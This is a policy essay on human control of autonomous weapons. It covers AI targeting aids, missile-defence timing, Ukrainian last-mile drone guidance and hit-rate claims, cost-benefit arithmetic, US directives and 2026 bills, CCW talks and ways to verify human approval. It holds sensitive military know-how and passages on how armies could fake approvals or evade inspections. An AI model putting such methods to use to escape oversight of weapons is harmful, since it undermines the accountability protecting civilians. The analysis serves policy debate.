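Lewis and Ilachinski drew on several thousand incidents to find where AI could help most. They recommend software that would:

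- warn that someone has walked into the target area
- notice changes since planners estimated the civilian harm, such as extra cars beside a building
- detect that the crew has started following the wrong vehicle
- recognise a red cross or red crescent

All four tools alert a person, so an army could use them all under a rule that required human approval. In *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, Marguiles (2025) cites a legal argument that the duty of constant care includes using AI to give attack planners more information. An army could do this under the same rule. The rule could also let a weapon call off an attack by itself, since the rule is meant to stop machines from starting attacks.

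The CNA studies therefore give good reasons to use AI in targeting but little evidence that removing the person would save civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski also found that militaries were not choosing equipment for how well it protects civilians. An army that wants to use autonomy to reduce civilian deaths could start with these alerts.

### Seconds to decide

The drawback of waiting for approval is clearest in missile defence. Because the Earth curves, a ship's radar 20 metres above the water first detects a missile flying 5 metres above the water when it is about 28 kilometres away. The missile then arrives in about 90 seconds if it travels at 300 metres per second, or about 30 seconds at 900 metres per second.

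Suppose the crew needs 10 seconds to approve each interception, and the ship has to launch at least 15 seconds before impact. The crew can then approve seven interceptions against the slower missiles but only one against the faster ones. If eight fast missiles arrive together and each interception needs separate approval, the ship can't fire at seven of them in time. If the crew can approve fire against the whole group at once, 10 seconds is enough.

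Machines are also at their best in air defense. Lewis notes that software can already identify some airborne threats by how they move, for example by telling a hypersonic missile from an airliner. The Tornado shot down in 2003 shows the risk of classifying slower objects this way.

People can evidently stop flying the drones in a swarm without giving up the choice of targets. Serhiy Kupriienko runs Swarmer, a Ukrainian company that makes software for groups of drones. He told Reuters, in a 2024 report carried by the Kyiv Post, that pilots struggled with more than five drones and that it was "virtually impossible" for people to manage 10 or 20. But in Swarmer's design, a person still approves the strikes.

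Human approval takes time. If 100 drones each propose a target at once, the delay may not matter for a parked truck, but a moving column could be gone before a reviewer considers it. An army can add reviewers or accept that it will miss some targets. Either choice is a real disadvantage when attacking with large swarms.

### Jamming and the 80 percent figure

In Ukraine, both armies use huge numbers of first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using an onboard camera, usually into a target, where they explode. Jammers drown out the radio signal between the pilot and the drone. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar's study for the think tank CSIS, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within about 200 to 300 metres, so a pilot loses control just before impact. Hills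 and buildings can also block the signal, and Ukrainian jammers sometimes disrupt Ukrainian drones.

Engineers responded with *last-mile guidance*. The pilot finds a target and locks on to it from outside the jammed area, and software then flies the drone the rest of the way. A Ukrainian pilot told Reuters in November 2025 that a strike 20 kilometres away, on what appeared to be a Russian tank, would have been impossible without it.

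Bondar's study is the main source for the widely repeated claim that AI-guided drones hit their targets 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for new pilots. The study gives the lower figure as the usual rate without the guidance, not only the rate for beginners. Bondar based the study on dozens of interviews and writes that several people in Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed the figures were correct. The figures are therefore informed estimates rather than a published count of flights.

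The comparison with new pilots seems to come from the 2024 Reuters report. Max Makarchuk, the head of AI at Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that supports defence start-ups, said that most FPV units hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time and that the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10 percent. He predicted a rate of around 80 percent with AI.

Later evidence is mixed. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes guidance modules, told the Kyiv Independent that in preliminary results from one brigade the hit rate rose from 20 to 80 percent. But Euromaidan Press (2025), summarising an article in *Forbes*, reported that frontline commanders had seen mixed results. According to DW, Ukrainian soldiers reportedly found a low hit rate in 2025 tests of a drone made by the German company Helsing, which disputes this. Hits are also hard to count because jamming can cut off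 the video. *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that one software company told Reuters it could not always confirm strikes visually.

The guidance probably helps a great deal. At a hit rate of 15 percent, an army needs about seven drones on average for each hit (1 ÷ 0.15), and at 75 percent it needs between one and two. Bondar's interviewees described a similar drop, from eight or nine drones per target to one or two. Highly skilled pilots already hit 30 to 50 percent of the time, so their improvement is closer to double than fivefold.

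But a "hit" in these figures means that the drone reached the target its pilot had chosen, or came within what operators call a reasonable radius of it. If the pilot locks on to a civilian van and the drone destroys it, that counts as a hit. The figures measure how well the software flies the drone to a chosen target, and are no evidence that it can choose a lawful target itself.

Requiring a person to choose each target would preserve this whole improvement, but requiring that someone be able to stop the attack until impact would remove much of it, because the drone works by continuing its attack after the link has failed. At 100 kilometres per hour, a drone that locks on from 1 kilometre away flies for 36 seconds. In that time a civilian could walk up to the target, and nobody could call the drone back. Rules could limit that time by setting a maximum distance for the lock.

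Armies can also keep a pilot in control of a drone throughout its flight, despite jamming, by connecting the two with a cable. Euromaidan Press reports that Russia introduced drones in 2024 that trail a fibre-optic cable. Jammers cannot block signals in the cable, but it limits how far the drone can fly.

The requirement would limit the use of drones that look for their own targets. The Ukrainian company ZIR wants its drones to search a zone and attack what they find without any communication. Its software already recognises infantry, tanks and civilian cars, according to Bondar. Such a drone could attack where jamming prevents a pilot from seeing, but it would choose its target without a human.

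Military use still seems mostly to stop short of full autonomy. In June, Valle (2026) wrote in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that pilots still flew the drones manually until the final approach, and that full autonomy might be possible but was hardly desirable for the military. In October, Kakissis (2026) reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that President Zelenskyy had warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as the following year. A human control requirement is a small disadvantage for Ukraine today but could soon become a much larger one.

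### An enemy who ignores the rule

An army that keeps people in control may lose to one that does not. Trumbull notes that the United States, Russia and China are investing heavily in military AI because they expect it to give them an advantage. Myers and Tucker reported in October 2026 that each of the American armed services would set up its own part of a new command for autonomous warfare (*Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

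For Ukraine, a rule that requires more drone pilots also puts more soldiers in danger, because pilots work near the front and are a priority target for Russian fire. Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia, and Bondar describes replacing Ukrainian soldiers with machines as an "existential necessity" for the country's forces.

How much AI's military advantage supports removing human control depends on where that advantage comes from. The gains reported from Ukraine come mostly from last-mile guidance, after a person has chosen the target. They show that an army without AI guidance would be at a disadvantage, but not that an army whose pilots choose the targets would lose to one that lets software choose them.

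If machine selection did prove decisive, that would still be a stronger argument against requiring human control unilaterally than against a treaty. An army that drops human control loses much of its advantage if its opponent does the same, and both then face the failures. Each would be better off if both kept control, but neither can safely do so without a way to check on the other. States have sometimes handled this by making restraint conditional. Many that joined the 1925 ban on using chemical weapons reserved the right to reply in kind. A similar reservation would reduce the danger of being the only side to comply, but armies would then keep autonomous weapons ready and could release them in a hurry.

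### When the requirement pays for itself

Suppose a human control requirement costs 20 civilian lives a year, mainly because slower defences miss some missiles. Suppose it would also prevent a shared failure that would kill 2,000 people. On average, the requirement saves more lives than it costs if the yearly chance of the failure is above

20 / 2,000 = 1 percent

| Yearly chance of the failure | Lives saved per year, on average | Result after subtracting the 20 |
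|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 18 more deaths |
| 1% | 20 | No difference |
| 10% | 200 | 180 fewer deaths |

The example assumes that human control always prevents the failure. If supervisors stop only a share r of such failures, the break-even chance becomes 20 / (r × 2,000). It rises to 1.7 percent if they stop 60 percent and to 5 percent if they stop 20 percent. Poor supervision therefore weakens the case for the requirement, even if its supporters are right about the size of the danger.

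The two sides cannot settle which row of the table is right, because experience provides little evidence and tests cannot make up for it. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 10 percent, an army still has a 35 percent chance of getting through ten years without one (0.9 to the 10th power). Its chance of doing so is 90 percent if the yearly risk is 1 percent, and 99 percent if the risk is 0.1 percent. After a quiet decade, a supporter of the requirement can say the army was lucky, and an opponent can say the weapons are safe. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the yearly risk is below 1 percent would take about 300 years without a disaster, and the weapons and the enemy's tricks would have to stay the same throughout.

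People therefore rely on comparisons, and whether they expect a disaster sooner or later or expect engineers to prevent one depends on whether they think of Three Mile Island or airliners. They can also disagree about the other numbers. If the requirement causes 5 deaths a year instead of 20, the break-even chance falls to 0.25 percent, and if it causes 100, it rises to 5 percent. Someone who gives each death in a mass failure five times the weight, because such a failure could start a war, would accept a requirement that causes 20 deaths a year at a chance of 0.2 percent.

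The calculation is still useful because it does not require an exact probability. A failure that could kill at most 20 people would have to happen every year to justify the requirement, so a few small weapons over open sea probably do not need it. For a thousand armed drones above a city, a very small chance of failure might be enough to justify it.

### What exemptions would leave

A narrower rule would cost less, but each exemption also lets some failures back in. Suppose that 15 of the 20 yearly deaths come from slower missile defence and 4 from attacks that jamming prevents. Suppose also that missile defences account for 10 percent of the chance of a shared failure, and drones hunting in areas that a commander has approved for 70 percent. An exemption saves lives on average if the yearly chance of failure is below the figure in the last column:

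| Exemption | Lives saved per year | Share of failures let back in | Deaths in a failure | Saves lives if the yearly chance is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence against incoming munitions | 15 | 10% | 2,000 | 7.5% |
| Approved areas and target types | 4 | 70% | 2,000 | 0.3% |
| The same, with few drones at a time | 4 | 70% | 100 | 5.7% |

These inputs are invented, but the difference between the first two rows is probably real. Waiting does the most harm in missile defence, and missiles are among the easiest targets to recognise, so exempting missile defence is worthwhile for anyone who does not expect a disaster within a few years. But the exemption has to be narrow, because the Patriot crews that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 also believed they were firing at incoming missiles.

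Letting commanders approve an area and a type of target would avoid most of the disruption from jamming. A commander might authorise attacks on armoured vehicles in one valley until six in the evening, and the drones could then continue without a radio link. But the software would identify the vehicles, and nobody could stop an attack if it made a mistake. This exemption removes much of the protection the requirement was meant to provide, unless the army also limits how many drones it releases before someone checks the results.

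With both exemptions in place, a human control requirement would mainly hinder attacks on people, and on vehicles in towns, when the operator has lost contact or has too many targets to check. An army would have to cancel or delay some of these attacks, and some of its soldiers would die as a result. These are also the attacks in which a learned recogniser is most likely to mistake a civilian for a target.

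## What governments have written into rules

A rule restricting those attacks must state what the person in control has to be able to do. Governments that want the weapons have to accept the rule, and outsiders need a way to check that armies obey it. Some of the most detailed texts come from the United States, where the Pentagon has had a policy since 2012 and members of Congress tried in 2026 to write parts of it into law. The UN talks in Geneva have produced less, because any country can block an agreement.

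### The Pentagon's directive

The US Department of Defense rewrote Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in January 2023. The department says the directive's purpose is to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", or attacks nobody meant to make.

The central requirement is that designers leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when people use force. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, pointed out that the Pentagon left this phrase unchanged and American diplomats had relied on it for years at the UN. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities. The vague wording allows one standard to cover both a ship's missile defence and a drone over a city, but it also allows a commander who wants very little human involvement to call that appropriate.

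The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires testers to check that a weapon works in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt to it. Operators must have controls that a trained person can readily understand, feedback on the weapon's status, and clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. The weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further instructions from its operator.

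The rule on ending an attack works for failures that the weapon can detect, such as running past a deadline. It does not help if a drone in the right valley at the right time mistakes an ambulance for an armoured vehicle, because the drone would detect no breach of its limits and would attack.

Most autonomous weapons also need senior approval before formal development and again before the military fields them. Each time, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree. Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt unless they target people. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. Congress included a provision on autonomous weapons waivers in the defence law for 2026, and LawAI, a legal research institute, lists it among the law's notable parts.

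The directive bans no type of autonomous weapon, as an article in War on the Rocks points out. It also does not cover mines, unguided munitions or autonomous cyber weapons. It is precautionary because developers must satisfy reviewers before the military gets the weapon. But the reviewers belong to the department that wants the weapon, and that department can rewrite the policy at any time.

Deveraux (2026) also finds that the policy covers how to develop and approve these weapons but gives little guidance on how soldiers should use them. Deveraux proposes a framework for their use based on certification (mainly training), authority, restrictions and accountability. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 support the emphasis on training.

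The 2023 version was still the basis for debate in the summer of 2026. The House Armed Services Committee published a subcommittee draft with a section on updating the policy, and the Senate Armed Services Committee went further.

### What the Senate committee proposed

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and spell out some of what it means. Weapons would have to:

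- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or end an attack
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets
- comply with international law and the rules of engagement

Most of this text came from two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The text also uses parts of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes that proposal as an attempt to keep humans in authority over lethal force. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

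A strict reading of the framework might exclude a weapon like the Harpy, which nobody can stop once it is searching for a radar. But a weapon can "allow for" supervision, as the framework requires, without anybody watching it. The requirement for manual control also assumes that a person can do the weapon's job by hand, which is realistic for a drone hunting parked trucks but not for a ship defending itself against eight fast missiles.

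The committee would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that weapons work against adaptive adversaries, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Finding rare failures takes thousands of trials, so a legal duty to test would achieve little if the office could not afford to run them.

The most useful addition may be a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. When thousands of weapons share a flaw, a near miss with one can warn the people using the others. Crews can only report failures they notice, but a repository could have helped with the Patriot's ghost tracks, for example, if crews had reported them before anyone fired.

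The framework would also ban the use of autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". US policy already forbids agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions, according to *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026). This policy is broader than the proposed ban because it also covers the information a president receives. In the false alarm of 1983, the danger was that people would launch missiles because a machine had misinformed them, and a ban on AI launch decisions would not prevent that. However, a later president could drop the policy without asking Congress, while repealing a law would require Congress to act.

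The committee did not adopt a separate proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets.

### From committee to law

The version of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) that the committee sent to the full U.S. Senate on 15 June has one section on policy for autonomous weapons and another on human oversight of the use of force. By contrast, the House draft called for guidelines on AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Those guidelines would cover targeting software such as Maven.

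The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the compromise between the two chambers, is dated 8 December. Its early sections include standards for autonomous defences against small drones and autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. Provisions often change or disappear in such negotiations, and it is unconfirmed whether the Senate committee's framework survived, so for now the framework is best treated as a proposal.

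### The texts against the five conditions

A human fail-safe needs independent information, time, an understanding of the system, authority to refuse, and a means of stopping the weapon that survives the failure. Senator Adam Schiff's rival bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), comes closer to these conditions than the other two texts:

| Condition | Directive 3000.09 | Senate committee, as reported | Schiff's bill |
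|---|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Feedback on the weapon's status | "Adequate monitoring data" | Live feedback, including on the quality of the weapon's data |
| Time | No minimum | None reported | No minimum |
| Understanding | Training and clear controls | Not spelled out | Clear controls, and training reviewed every quarter |
| Authority to refuse | "Appropriate" judgement | "Ultimate human responsibility" | A named commander has the final say |
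| A means of stopping | Procedures to turn functions off | A way to intervene, and manual control | Procedures to disable everything, and limits when the link fails |

None of the three clearly requires information from outside the weapon. Feedback on data quality would help if mud covered the camera, but not if an enemy had disguised a bus so well that the picture looked perfect.

Schiff's bill shows how hard it is to word a rule about lost communications. An uncrewed weapon that loses its link may not attack individual targets, specific groups, or classes or types of target that an operator has not already selected. On a strict reading, the operator must have picked out the particular vehicle or formation. On a loose reading, the operator could select "tanks" before launch, and the drone could then search for and attack tanks all day without contact. The drafters probably mentioned classes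 and types to close a loophole, but doing so may have made the loose reading possible.

The bill also requires a "designated commander" to review any attack on a target that nobody has authorised before. It defines the commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. Taken literally, that could be a general far from the fighting who has no time to examine an attack before deciding whether to refuse it.

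Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes filling the gap in the rules with a legal minimum time for human decisions. Commanders could waive it, and it would not apply to urgent defences. The group argues that without at least a few seconds to think, an operator can become a rubber stamp. That is true, but a few seconds is a short minimum. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute, and officers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender. A much longer minimum would prevent more careless approvals but also let more real targets escape.

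The group also wants developers to document a system's training data, assessments and known failure modes before they can win a contract. This would help a reviewer judge how far to trust the test results, though the documents would not cover undiscovered failures.

### The expert group's draft in Geneva

The CCW's expert group has agreed more easily on limits than on control. Its 2023 report, which needed the consent of both the United States and Russia, said states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its use. The group then began drafting elements of a possible agreement, and by 2025 the draft included the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

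"Context-appropriate" gives governments much the same freedom as "appropriate" does in the Pentagon's directive. But "control" requires more than judgement, because a commander can exercise judgement before launch and then have no way to stop the weapon. The US delegation rejected the words "human control" in 2026, and the group adopted a report in September. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that the two countries had heavily watered the report down. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

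### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. According to Jurist, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding agreement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were only open to it. The convention has 128 parties. Løvold also reports that a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

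Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised negotiations of any kind. The United States preferred voluntary norms. From Løvold's account, one can follow how the supporters gave way:

| Time | Wording on the table |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
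| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The expert group will work on this instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will then decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, and a single objection could again prevent a binding protocol.

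Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Thöni's view has some merit, because the group's earlier task was only to formulate elements of an instrument and it can now draft a whole one. But the group already had trouble agreeing on the elements, and the new mandate gives Russia and the United States no reason to accept more than they did in September.

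The loss of the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter as much as the undecided question of whether the text will be legally binding. A binding protocol that only restated existing law would still leave each government to decide what to do with a weapon whose error rate nobody knows. A careful army could at least follow a voluntary text that set a maximum area, duration and number of weapons.

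Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, where no single country could block it, as governments did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, and several of the countries that invest most in autonomous weapons would probably stay out of a treaty on them too. The treaty could still influence those countries' armies indirectly, for example if their allies refused to host or buy the weapons.

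### What the American and Chinese leaders left unwritten

Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not say what these would be (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that this agreement appears in no written statement from the talks.

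A person who switches on a drone and leaves is involved in its attacks but does not control them. The Chinese wording is stronger, but it concerns AI in general and does not specify what control over a weapon would require. China has also proposed a very narrow ban in Geneva. A 2022 Chinese working paper describes unacceptable weapons as having several features together, one of which is that nobody can terminate them once they start. If the ban covers only weapons with all of these features, a manufacturer could avoid it by adding an off switch, even one that no operator would have time to use.

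Even a vague written statement would have been more useful, because diplomats could have quoted it. They can quote the published accounts of the November 2024 meeting at which Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nuclear launch is also the easier case, because both countries already have strong reasons to keep that decision with their leaders, and neither has to give up a weapon it wants.

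### Whether an outsider could tell

Even if governments agreed that a person must approve every attack, an investigator looking at a destroyed truck could not tell whether anyone had approved the strike. Video from the drone might not settle it either. With last-mile guidance, a pilot chooses the target and the drone flies the final approach itself, much as it would if it had selected the target.

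Wreckage can sometimes show that a rule was broken. If a captured drone has no receiver of any kind, nobody could have stopped it after launch. A receiver shows that somebody could have been in control, but not that anyone was.

Inspections of stored weapons cannot rule out later changes to their settings. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones and has set 50 of them to attack without approval. Inspectors who could read the software of 60 drones chosen at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 50 (1 − 0.95^60). But the army could change the setting on every drone after the inspectors left, whereas building a hidden missile would take months. Few armies would let foreigners read the software anyway, since it might reveal how to fool the weapon.

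Records of each attack are more promising, and both the Senate committee and Schiff would require them. Schiff's version covers the operator's actions as well as the weapon's data and logic, in enough detail for someone to review the attack later. A government could edit such records before showing them to anyone. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to make this harder, which would work roughly as follows:

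1. The weapon's control system saves what the operator saw, what the operator did and when.
2. A program turns the file into a short code, called a *hash*, that changes completely if anyone alters a single character.
3. The army immediately sends the hash, but not the file, to a neutral body.
4. If someone later disputes the attack, the army hands over the file, and investigators check that it still produces the same hash.

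The neutral body learns nothing secret unless there is a dispute. The army cannot rewrite the file afterwards, but it could fake the approval at the time, perhaps by having a program press the button. It could also leave an attack out of the records. Investigators might catch the omission by comparing the number of records with the number of munitions used, if the army gave them honest figures for both.

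Genuine records could also reveal whether the approval meant anything. Suppose a reviewer approved all 500 targets that the software proposed. If 2 percent of the proposals were wrong and the reviewer caught 60 percent of the wrong ones, the chance of no rejections at all would be

(1 − 0.02 × 0.6)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002

or about 1 in 400. Either the software was much better than that or the reviewer was hardly checking. Investigators could look at how long each approval took, and an army that planted known errors among the proposals could show them the reviewer's catch rate. None of this is possible if the only record is a note that a human was in the loop.

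Physical limits are easier to check than human control. Inspectors can measure a drone's warhead, fuel and ammunition, and see whether it has a self-destruct timer. A software update cannot make a warhead larger. These limits would restrict the damage a weapon could do if nobody was really in control, though they would not show who chose a target.
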